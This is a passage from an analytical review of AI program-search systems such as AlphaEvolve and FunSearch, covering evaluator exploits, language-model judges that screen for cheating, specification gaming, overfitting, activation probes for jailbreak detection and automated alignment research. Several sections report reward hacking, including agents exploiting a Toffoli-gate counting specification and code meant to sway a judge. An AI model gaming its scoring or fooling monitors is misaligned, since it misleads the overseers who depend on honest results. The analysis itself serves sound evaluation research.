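A language model can look for cheating that no test covers. Gabor and colleagues gave judge models the problem and the submitted program, and checked their verdicts against human review. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed four cheats. All the judges did worse on the nine problems whose tests contained errors or rejected some correct answers, where what counted as cheating was often debatable.

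The researchers conclude that judges are highly effective and that hidden tests add little. The evidence is promising but limited, because the comparison had only 12 confirmed cases. People also mainly reviewed programs that an automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that fooled every method would probably not appear in the error counts. Gabor and colleagues add that other researchers found judges much less reliable on larger codebases.

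A search is also a harder test for a judge than a benchmark is. Gabor and colleagues report that in METR's more complex tasks, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of cheats and wrongly flagged 4.6% of legitimate work. If a search produced 10,000 programs and 100 of them were exploits, a judge with those error rates would miss about 17 exploits and reject about 455 legitimate programs. One missed exploit with a high enough score can take over the search, and its descendants will probably contain the same trick the judge missed. The code might even include a comment designed to persuade the judge.

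Ishibashi and colleagues tested their system, Vesper, on circle packing, and in some runs a second model acted as a judge that reviewed programs. The judge kept absurd scores out of the results but didn't improve the best valid packing. With the stronger model, runs with a judge produced about a quarter fewer programs than those without one for the same number of tokens. They don't report how often the judge was right.

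A simple limit on the score would have caught the worst exploits with almost no extra computation. The circles must fit in a square of area 1 without overlapping, so their total area can't exceed 1. This means the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.877. Vesper's false scores of more than 10 billion would fail that test. A judge is more useful for exploits that stay below such a limit, but Vesper's experiment doesn't show how well the judge finds them.

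### Human review

People review programs slowly and inconsistently, and a search can produce thousands overnight, so they usually read only the winning program or investigate a score that seems too good. These checks have caught several exploits, but they depend on someone being suspicious, and evolved programs are often long and full of code that does nothing, which makes them hard to review.

The quantum team's researchers instead reviewed the specification before a run and left Lean to check the programs. A specification is normally much shorter than the programs and proofs it governs, and one review covers every program in the search. But any mistake in the specification also affects every program.

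### What a proof cannot check

A proof shows that a program meets its specification. It can't show that the specification describes what people wanted.

Gabor and colleagues recall an early example from GenProg, a system that repaired programs by genetic search. Its task was to sort lists, and the checker tested only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. Requiring a proof in Lean would not have exposed the flaw, because an empty list is in order and the program therefore provably met the specification. The specification also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

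The quantum work had the same problem. Agents improved their official scores without improving the circuit by exploiting the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, a common building block of quantum circuits. The verifier could not catch this because the programs met the specification as written. Researchers and agent teams noticed the problem and revised the specification.

A specification can also be too strict. To match the earlier work, the specification for the light-sensitive molecule required correct results even for states that can't occur in nature, which may have ruled out more efficient circuits. For the enzyme, the researchers fixed the mathematical form of the molecule's energy, which excluded the kind of change behind several recent advances.

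An evaluator may correctly measure the wrong quantity. Early quantum computers will probably be limited more by qubits than by gates, so a score that multiplies the two may not reflect what matters most. The three scientific simulations largely avoid this problem because they reduce both numbers. The enzyme circuit, for example, went from 481 qubits to 333, according to Infobae.

The same difficulty arises when a model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. The translated theorem may differ from the one people meant, so a successful Lean check doesn't guarantee that the original proof is correct. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), which presents another framework for AI-written quantum algorithms, cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on this problem.

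People can make a specification safer by testing it on programs they know to be bad. For example, if a program that always returns an empty list passes a specification for sorting, the specification is missing a condition. But a long search may find a bad program that nobody thought to test.

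## Whether evolved programs work outside the tests that scored them

A program can do its task properly on every test case and still do badly on later ones. Suppose a search evolves a rule for assigning jobs to computers and scores it on last month's jobs. The rule might place those jobs well only because it relies on a quirk of that month, such as an unusual number of jobs that needed a lot of memory. Its score is correct, but it will do worse next month. This is overfitting, or fitting the test cases so closely that performance suffers on others. Unlike an evaluator exploit, which can be stopped by fixing the evaluator's code, overfitting only shows up on different test cases.

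A program used to construct a single mathematical object doesn't have to work on anything else. FunSearch's eight-dimensional, 512-point cap set would still contain no lines if the program that built it failed in every other dimension. But a scheduling rule or a classifier has to handle cases that the evaluator never included, so its score is only an estimate of how well it will do.

### Google's data-centre rule

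Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors, and they are stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that ranks the available machines for each job, which Novikov and colleagues give in full:

`score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)`

Here c is the processing power the job needs divided by the amount the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory. A higher score is better. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule prefers machines whose free resources match the proportions of the job. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

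| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 processors, 24 GB |
| 2 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | nothing |
| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 | 2 processors, 56 GB |

The last machine would be left with a lot of memory and hardly any processors, so the rule ranks it last. More surprisingly, the rule ranks the machine with plenty of room above the one the job would fill exactly.

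The search started from the rule Google was already using and scored candidates in a simulator built on past snapshots of workloads and capacity across Google's machines. The new rule also beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used, so Google introduced it across the whole fleet. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

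This is the best evidence so far that an evolved program can keep its advantage in real use. It probably helped that the formula has no adjustable constants that the search could have tuned to particular months. Borg also removes machines that can't run the job before the rule ranks the rest, so a poor choice can waste capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit. But the figures come from Google, and outsiders can't tell how closely the simulator's predicted gain matched the 0.7%, because Novikov and colleagues don't report it. They also describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads, so another company might gain less from it, or nothing.

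### FunSearch's packing rules

FunSearch had produced a simpler relative of this rule in 2023, for packing items into bins as they arrive. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a replacement on generated sequences with as many items as those in a benchmark called OR1. They then tested it on OR1 and on three benchmarks with progressively more items. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which a program usually can't reach without seeing all the items in advance:

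| | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |
| Evolved rule | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |

The lead of FunSearch's evolved rule over best fit grew from about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points on problem sizes that the search had never scored. On another kind of data, meant to resemble real scheduling problems, the evolved rule came within 0.03% of the minimum for 100,000 items, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

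One of the published rules gives a bin with b units free the score 1,000 − b(b − s) for an item of size s. For the tightest-fitting bin only, it then multiplies this score by s and subtracts (b − s)⁴. Suppose the item has size 40 and the bins have 55, 60 and 150 units free. Best fit would choose the first bin and leave a gap of 15, which may be too small for any later item. The evolved rule scores the bins −43,625, −200 and −15,500, so it chooses the second. If the first bin had only 42 units free, it would score 36,624 and the rule would choose it. The rule therefore fills a bin when the fit is tight and otherwise leaves a more useful gap. A longer sequence is more likely to contain an item that fits such a gap, which is probably why the lead grows.

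The same rule generalises to longer sequences but not to different units. If we measure everything in units a tenth as large, the item has size 400 and the bins have 420, 600 and 1,500 units free. The packing problem is the same, but the rule now chooses the second bin instead of the first, which fits more tightly, because its constant of 1,000 and its fourth power suit only a certain range of sizes. Google's scheduling formula avoids this dependence on units by using only ratios.

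### Evolved probes for Gemini

A less successful case comes from Google DeepMind's work on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that needed far less compute than a second language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe as the seed program and let it generate and score about 2,500 designs in one run.

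The main measure was test error, an average that gives more weight to the mistakes the team most wanted to avoid. It fell from 3.53% for the seed design to 2.53% for the best evolved one. Two designs the researchers made by hand scored 2.50% and 2.64%, and the differences between these three were not statistically significant. A probe of the same type as the seed, trained directly on very long prompts, did slightly better at 2.38% but cost 22 times as much to train.

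Kramár and colleagues plot the improvement during the search without giving figures, and say that the gain on the main tests was smaller than one would expect from the curve. They also say that the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the seed and a perfect probe, but a fall from 3.53% to 2.53% closes only 28% of it. The larger figure probably uses the search's own weighting of mistakes, since the team ran AlphaEvolve before settling on the final weighting.

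Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise. Training the same design twice from different random starting values gives two probes of different quality, so an ordinary design can get a good score by luck. They believe this explains a large early improvement in their search. If 2,500 designs were equally good and the evaluator trained each one once, the luckiest would typically score about 3.5 standard deviations better than the average. Training each design four times and averaging the results would halve that false gain but take four times as much computing. The team did average over several training runs. They also experimented with a simulation of the search, in which each program's score was a random improvement plus random noise, to judge whether more accurate scoring was worth the extra computing.

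Noise is only part of the explanation. The overall figure also hides large changes in opposite directions:

| Type of mistake | Seed design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| Missed attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
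| False alarms on short harmless prompts | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The evolved design got much better at detecting attacks in long prompts, which counted toward the search's score, but worse at detecting jailbreaks, which didn't. An earlier design from the same run missed 42.3% of the jailbreak attacks. Some of the decline may be a trade-off, because a probe that raises fewer false alarms on short prompts tends to miss more attacks. But the search also didn't favor designs that stayed good at detecting jailbreaks, because its evaluator didn't measure that ability.

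The test was also not completely independent, because the evaluator used some of the long-prompt data during the search that the study otherwise reserved for testing. Kramár and colleagues argue that this did little damage, because the evolved designs also performed well on a different model with different data. However, the evolved designs did not improve on the seed design in that second test. They scored 0.930 and the seed scored 0.933, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

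The team advises starting with a small run, checking measures that the search isn't optimising, and finding out why those lag behind before paying for a larger run. They warn that building and repairing the evaluator takes a lot of work. Each time researchers change the evaluator in response to held-out tests, those tests influence the next search. After several rounds, the researchers need new data for a fair final test.

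### Case studies in computer systems

Researchers who design schedulers, databases and networks often have simulators and recorded workloads already, which makes their field convenient for program search. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, tried it on 11 problems, mainly with OpenEvolve, for $20 or less each. Seven of them show the range of results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
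| Running jobs with deadlines on discounted machines | 7% higher savings than the best published rule |
| The same task across several regions | 26% cheaper than the team's own baseline |
| Balancing a language model's work across chips | equal balance, 2 or 5 times as fast |
| Deciding which chips should hold which models | 18.5% cheaper than the published method |
| Reordering tables before a language model reads them | similar reuse of stored work, 3 or 3.9 times as fast |
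| Moving data between cloud providers | matched the best published cost |
| Compressing a model's weights | similar size, but predictions 14.2% worse |

Where the table gives two figures, the paper's text and its summary table disagree.

The first task is the most useful for judging generalisation. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at a discount of 60% to 90%, but can take them back at any time, and the job loses time restarting after each interruption. The best published rule compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and uses any available machine when the job falls behind. This can lead to a series of short rentals that achieve little. The evolved rule tracks how stable the discounted machines have been lately. It waits when they look unreliable and there is time to spare, and uses full-price machines when the deadline gets close.

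During the search, the evaluator used only 30% of the recorded availability traces, to reduce overfitting. Cheng and colleagues then scored the winner on the full set, which seems to include that 30%. The average gain of 7% could therefore be partly, but not entirely, due to overfitting. No trace improved by more than 16.7%, so even if every trace used in the search improved by that much, the others would need to improve by about 2.8% on average to produce the overall figure, assuming all traces count equally.

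The accounts of the load-balancing, table-reordering and transaction-scheduling studies don't mention separate test workloads. Transaction scheduling means ordering database operations so that they rarely have to wait for each other. When the program had to work quickly and without full knowledge of the operations, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the model had probably seen in training. With those restrictions removed, it found schedules that took 34% less time (the summary table gives 20%). But the comparison was with the algorithm designed for the harder conditions, so part of the gain may come from the easier task.

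A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third open system, GEPA, on ten tasks. Each system had three runs of 100 iterations with each of two models. On eight tasks, the best combination of system and model had a better average score than the human design. On the discounted-machine task, GEPA's average beat the published rule with both models, while the other two systems' averages fell short of it with either model. A single successful run, like the one in the first study, can therefore overstate what a search usually achieves.

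In both papers, Cheng and colleagues list overfitting among the dangers. In the first, they describe hard-coded or narrow programs that do worse on traces the search hasn't used. In the follow-up, they limited the evaluator for the discounted-machine task to a single pattern of availability, and the results got worse. For example, if discounted machines always came back within an hour in the tests, a rule that waited for them would score very well, but it would miss deadlines wherever the machines were unavailable for a day. In the follow-up, Cheng and colleagues recommend varied tests that include unusual cases.

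The simulator is the other source of doubt, even when the workloads vary. The transaction-scheduling simulator assumes that every operation takes one unit of time, and the load-balancing simulator is 168 lines of code. A program could handle new workloads well in such a simulator and still perform poorly on a real system. Google tested for this in its rollout, but most of these case studies used only simulation.

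### From small cases to a formula for every size

Mathematicians face a version of the same problem when a program works for every size they have tried. Place n points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside, making sure that no three lines cross at one point. For n from 1 to 5 the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A program that returned 2ⁿ⁻¹ would pass every one of these tests, but six points give 31 regions, not 32. The correct formula is

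`1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24`

which gives 256 for ten points, half of what the doubling rule predicts.

The search for large Bruhat intervals had this problem at first. It later found a construction that became a general result only when Ellenberg and colleagues proved it for every power of 2. The proof covers infinitely many sizes, which no held-out test can do.

An idea in an evolved program can generalise even if the program itself doesn't. People found a symmetry in FunSearch's admissible-set program that helped at larger sizes, whether or not the program would have worked there.

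Showing a model fewer earlier solutions may help it write a more general program. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted programs that worked across many sizes, they sometimes showed AlphaEvolve the best earlier solutions only for small sizes. They thought this encouraged more fundamental ideas, but they observed it on only a handful of problems and didn't test it in a controlled comparison. A plausible reason is that a model can copy or patch solutions one by one if it has them for every size, but has to find a rule if it has only a few small ones.

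Limiting the examples in the prompt is compatible with the advice from systems research to use varied tests, because the prompt and the evaluator are separate parts of the search. Georgiev and colleagues limited the examples that the model saw, while Cheng and colleagues got worse results when they limited the cases that the evaluator scored. A search can put a few small examples in the prompt and still score programs on a wide range of sizes, which exposes any pattern that holds only for the small ones.

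### When gains carry over

The quality of the test cases seems to matter most. Google's simulator used the company's own workloads, and the rule then had to handle more of the same kind of work. The probe search left out a type of attack that the finished probe would face, and the probe did worse on that type. A broad evaluator needs to include every kind of failure that people care about, though not every future case.

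Simple rules are also more likely to work on new data, because they have fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the old data. Google's formula has four terms and no tuned constants. The final evolved probe had gates, penalties and several other additions, but did no better than simpler designs made by hand. Simplicity isn't enough, though, since FunSearch's packing rule is only a few lines long and still depends on the units used to measure size.

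Finally, the gain has to be large compared with the noise in the score. A small difference between two probes may disappear when the team retrains them.

These conditions come from comparing a few projects that differ in many other ways. Teams are also more likely to publish a rule that worked after deployment than one they had to withdraw. The follow-up by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to a proper experiment, because it varied the range of test cases for one task and compared the results. A stronger study would repeat many searches with narrow and broad evaluators, with and without a limit on program length, and test every winning program on the same new data.

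## Whether the method extends to problems that are costly or hard to check

A computer can check a cap set in seconds, but no program can determine whether a new drug works. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's reliance on an automatic evaluator "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". They add that people can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences.

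Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing automatic evaluator. How well a substitute works depends on why the problem is hard to check.

### Four obstacles

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. For program search, four obstacles matter most:

- **Checking is slow.** A new way of training a large model may take weeks to show whether it works, even if everyone will accept the result.
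- **Checking costs money or laboratory work.** A test on living cells uses up materials and a skilled person's time.
- **The score is only a proxy.** A benchmark can count how often a model lies under pressure in a few hundred set situations, but its developer wants a model that is honest everywhere.
- **People disagree about what is good.** Two editors may rank the same ten essays differently without either making a mistake.

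Faster equipment and bigger budgets help when checks are slow or expensive, but they don't fix a misleading proxy or settle a real disagreement. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects AI to automate tasks that are expensive to verify much sooner than tasks that are hard to verify for other reasons. That seems right, because an expensive test still gives a definite answer.

### What fits in a month

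The table shows how many candidates a team can evaluate in 30 days and how long 15 improvements take if each builds on the one before, as in AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication search.

| Time per evaluation | One evaluator | 100 evaluators | 15 improvements in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 2,592,000 | 259,200,000 | 15 seconds |
| One hour | 720 | 72,000 | 15 hours |
| One week | 4 | 400 | 15 weeks |

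If testing a candidate takes one second, a single evaluator can test enough candidates for a search the size of FunSearch's. If it takes an hour, one evaluator can't test the thousands that AlphaEvolve typically needs, but 100 evaluators easily could. If it takes a week, even 100 evaluators would test fewer than 1,000.

Adding evaluators also doesn't shorten the chain in the last column. Novikov and colleagues warn that long evaluations limit how many changes can build on each other, unless each evaluation is split across many machines. Splitting the work can speed up a large computation, but not a cell culture that needs a week to grow.

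When checks are slow, the model's suggestions also need to be better. If one suggestion in 1,000 is an improvement, 720 evaluations have a 51% chance of including one, while four evaluations have a 0.4% chance. For four evaluations to have an even chance, about one suggestion in six would have to be an improvement, and most of the credit would then belong to the model rather than the search.

Cost also limits the search. If a laboratory test costs $1,000, testing 3,000 candidates costs $3 million, not counting the cost of the model. Most attempts to extend the method therefore replace the real test with a cheaper substitute.

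### Simulators

A simulator replaces an experiment with a calculation. Google's data-centre rule is still the best example, because measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's predictions.

In an impact report from May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team describes newer uses, including one for electricity grids. The task is to decide how much each power station should generate so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, while every voltage and power line stays within its limits. A computer can test whether a plan is feasible, meaning that it respects all the limits, by putting its numbers into the equations for the grid. AlphaEvolve helped to improve a neural network that proposes such plans. The share of cases in which the network found a feasible plan rose from 14% to over 88%, and the remaining plans would still need repair.

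That is a large gain, but it is DeepMind's own figure. The report doesn't give the size of the grids, the test method or the cost of the plans, which can be high even when the plans are feasible. It also doesn't say that any grid operator uses the network.

The report's logistics example comes from a customer, FM Logistic, which improved its routes by 10.4% over heavily optimised earlier ones and saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year. These figures imply that the routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year, so the result probably covers a small part of the company's operations. The report again describes no method. A program can calculate the length of a route exactly, but its calculation may leave out traffic or a blocked loading bay.

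### Recorded data

When nobody can simulate a process well, a search can score programs by how accurately they predict records of it. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve this way to study how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors.

They started from an existing set of 129,087 choices by 411 people, who had played games of 300 rounds against 15 simple computer opponents. They then had four language models play the same opponents under conditions as similar as possible, and recorded 90,000 choices for each model. Asking people to play again for every candidate program would have been impractical, but each program's predictions can be tested against the same recorded games as often as the search requires.

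Each candidate program reads the earlier moves and gives a probability for each possible next move. It scores well if it gives high probabilities to the moves players made. If it gives the moves made in three rounds probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, their product is 0.12, compared with 0.037 for the seed program, which always gives each move a probability of one third. The researchers fitted each program's adjustable numbers on one half of the data and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. A second score was higher for programs that were easier to read.

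The researchers report that the evolved programs modelled behaviour better than their baselines. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both track which moves have scored well and include a model for predicting the opponent. Gemini's program has a more elaborate opponent model and also accounts for what other moves would have scored. This is consistent with the strongest language models winning more often than people did.

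Recorded data can show that a program predicts behaviour, but not that it has found the cause. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues say that their programs may not correspond to the real mechanisms. Two programs can make the same predictions against these 15 opponents for different reasons, and only new games against a different kind of opponent would tell them apart. This limitation is a much bigger weakness in medicine or economics, where people want to know what happens if they intervene.

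### Language models as judges

AI co-scientist, another Google system, works on scientific questions that no program can score. Separate agents propose hypotheses, review the literature and rank the proposals. Novikov and colleagues point out that both the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them are written in ordinary language. The system therefore can't test its candidates by running them, as AlphaEvolve does, and this testing lets AlphaEvolve continue for many more steps.

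AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses much as chess federations rank players. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time, and the winner gains rating points while the loser drops some. In the standard Elo system, a hypothesis with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

`1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))`

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. The ratings turn many separate opinions into one number, which a search can then use for selection.

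But the score predicts only which hypotheses the judge will prefer. If the judge favors well-known genes or confident writing, hypotheses with those features will rank higher, and more matches will only measure that preference more precisely. The cheap models that played AlphaEvolve's three guards showed how far a search can manipulate a judge of this kind.

Laboratory tests have supported some of AI co-scientist's suggestions. In the best-known case, it proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that such results support a candidate under the reported search and test conditions, but don't establish a clinically validated therapy or a general biological mechanism.

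If a laboratory tests only highly ranked drugs and some of them work, that is little evidence that the ranking is useful, because the low-ranked drugs might have worked just as often. Someone would have to test both groups to find out.

Novikov and colleagues say they haven't optimised AlphaEvolve for scores from language models. They suggest having a language model comment on high-level ideas first, then evaluating the ideas by running code once they have been implemented. This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't cover questions that can't be tested by running code.

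### Evolved evaluators

A search could also produce its own evaluator. Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MEMENTO* with programs that control simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to solve the Tower of Hanoi by moving a stack of four cubes from one container to another without ever putting a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves. In the other, a household robot had to put an apple in a microwave, switch it on, and put bread in the fridge.

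It is easy to write a test for success in either task, but the test gives only a yes or a no. A program that makes 14 correct moves fails just like one that never picks up a cube, so a search has nothing to build on. MEMENTO therefore evolves a graded evaluator before it evolves any control programs:

1. It runs a seed program ten times and records what happens.
2. A language model writes eight evaluators. Each one turns the recordings into a score from 0 to 1, with feedback on what went wrong.
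3. A language model judges the eight evaluators ten separate times, and the one with the most votes wins.
4. The model writes eight variants of the winner for the next round. After five rounds, MEMENTO freezes the final winner and uses it for the whole search.

Because the evaluator is frozen, the search can't drift towards an easier test. The results were striking:

| Version | Tower of Hanoi | Household task |
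|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97% success | 100% success |
| Evaluator written in one attempt | 0% | 0% |
| Evolved evaluator, but no combining of programs | 0% | 0% |

The full system's programs also often worked in conditions that the search had not used. They solved the Hanoi task in 87% of attempts with asymmetric objects and 63% with cylinders, and the household task in 78% of attempts in new kitchens. The best Hanoi program succeeded in nine of ten trials on a physical robot, after the researchers recalibrated some of its settings.

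Success fell to zero when the evaluator wasn't evolved (second row), but it also fell to zero when something else was removed (third row), so the second row isn't clear proof that evolving the evaluator is essential. Any weakness seems to cause total failure on these long tasks, so the comparison can't show how much better the evolved evaluators were. Each version was also run only three times.

Sygkounas and colleagues also checked whether programs with higher scores succeeded more often, and found correlations of 0.92 and 0.87. These results are encouraging, but they use only the best program from each generation of a few runs, and successive generations of one run have a lot in common.

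More importantly, the researchers could check whether the evolved evaluator was any good only because they already had an exact test of success, which the search for control programs never used. VeriEvolve's model-written evaluators had a similar safeguard in their human-written checkers. MEMENTO shows that a language model can write a graded score for a goal people already know how to recognise. If nobody could define the goal, people would have no way to tell a good evolved evaluator from a bad one.

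### Turning an open question into a checkable one

Sometimes people can change the question. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, present HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematical problems, of which all but ten are unsolved. None requires a proof. Each problem takes one of three forms that a program can check:

- **Find an exact formula** for a number that mathematicians can calculate only numerically.
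- **Beat a published record**, such as the smallest known version of some object.
- **Find an object that may not exist**, such as three 10×10 Latin squares that fit together in a particular way.

One problem asks for a formula for an integral from physics whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro answered with

`Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π`

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of factorials. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

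HorizonMath normally requires a formula to match the right answer to 20 digits, because a wrong formula can easily match a few. If someone tried a million unrelated formulas with values between 1 and 2, about ten would fall within 0.000005 of the right answer by chance. HorizonMath shows the model at most five significant figures of the answer, and a chance match to 20 digits is practically impossible. A match is still not a proof, and Wang, Motwani and colleagues call such formulas strong conjectures.

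The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 problems, or 11.5%. Seven were among the ten with known solutions, and the other six were new results, which experts then verified. Each model normally had one attempt per problem, so the score measures what a model can do without a search. It also shows how many easily checked problems remain unsolved, although newer models may do better.

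A program can pass the numerical check by calculating the integral numerically, which gives the value but no formula. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to look for forbidden methods. This check rejected 50 numerically correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reducing the agent's total from 60 to 10. Part of the evaluation still depends on a judge that can make mistakes, as Wang, Motwani and colleagues acknowledge.

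Changing the question can also remove what made it interesting. A mathematician may want to know why a number has a certain value, and a formula that matches the number to 20 digits may not explain it.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this approach on research goals that look much less like mathematics. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each one, they picked three to five public benchmarks and asked AI agents to raise the scores.

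Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, wrote the code and shared their results on a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model with two to seven billion parameters. A separate evaluator then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

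`gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)`

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps, the ordinary average would be about 60%, but the geometric mean would be about 20%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

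To prevent cheating, the researchers hid the test questions from the agents, and a second model read the code before each run. They also kept one benchmark for each of the ten failures completely secret, and the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. Results from agents that worked on only one benchmark didn't generalise.

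For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the researchers implemented and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people.

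Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because people couldn't see their results and try again. The agents also had far more attempts. Their winner was the best of about 150 methods, while people submitted about four ideas per failure. If every method had been equally likely to be the best, the agents would still have produced the winner about 97% of the time (150 in 154). Winning on all seven failures is therefore weak evidence that the agents have better ideas than people.

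It is better evidence that trying many ideas is worthwhile when a machine can score them. The model calls cost about $4 an hour for each agent. Five agents running for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, excluding training compute, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours. In a further experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

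The study avoids slow checking by using small models and short training runs, but it still relies on proxies. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them existed, and contrast them with harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. The secret benchmarks and Petri make it less likely that the agents just fitted the visible tests. But a deception benchmark tests for the lies its designers thought of, and Petri is also an automated test. Nobody has shown that the trained models behave better with real users over months.

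### Whether the checkable domain keeps growing

Optimists think the method is steadily extending to more problems. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI can learn a task more easily when the result is easier to verify. He writes that every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly thinks AI will do well at tasks it can practise, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He says practice requires an environment that the system can restart, try many times and get an automatic reward from.

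*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: there is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result has little noise, and the result grades answers instead of just passing or failing them. Slow checks fail the condition on speed, laboratory work usually doesn't allow many checks at once, a proxy gives a noisy result, and disagreement about the answer means there is no objective right one.

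Wei's strongest point is that people can often make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. With an answer key, a hard mathematics question can be checked by a quick comparison. HorizonMath's 20-digit values allow the same check for some open problems, and formal proof makes it easier to verify quantum programs too large to run. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects this pattern to spread to all knowledge work. He predicts that each document will come with a checklist showing that several language models have confirmed its facts, logic, novelty and readability.

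Wei's law is hard to test as it stands. If an easily checked problem stays unsolved, as most of HorizonMath's have, a defender can say that it's impossible to solve, or not yet possible. Cunningham's checklist also mixes facts with judgements. A model can compare a date with a reliable source, but it has to judge whether "the central idea is novel", and readers will disagree about whether the writing is readable.

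Sceptics reply that each extension lets the method cover more problems but makes evaluation less accurate. A simulator leaves things out, recorded data can't show causes, and judges' scores reflect their preferences. In the probe study, for example, the evolved probe did worse on a type of attack that the score left out. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people judge the results badly, because errors go unnoticed.

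How bad is the trade? Suppose a team can afford ten real tests, or can use a cheap proxy on 10,000 candidates, or both. If quality and the proxy's errors follow normal distributions, the team can expect its final choice to be this many standard deviations better than an average candidate:

| Method | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests on ten random candidates | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
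| Proxy chooses one of 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Proxy chooses ten, real tests choose one | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

A proxy used alone beats ten real tests once the correlation between its score and the real test result exceeds about 0.4. Using both is best in every column, even when the proxy is poor. On these assumptions, it is often worth using a less accurate evaluator that can check more candidates, provided that the final choice is based on real tests.

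These assumptions favour the optimistic conclusion, though. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the ten candidates with the highest proxy scores could all owe those scores to error. The real tests would reveal this, but the team would have no candidates left to choose from. Where people disagree about what is good, there is no real test to run on the final candidates.

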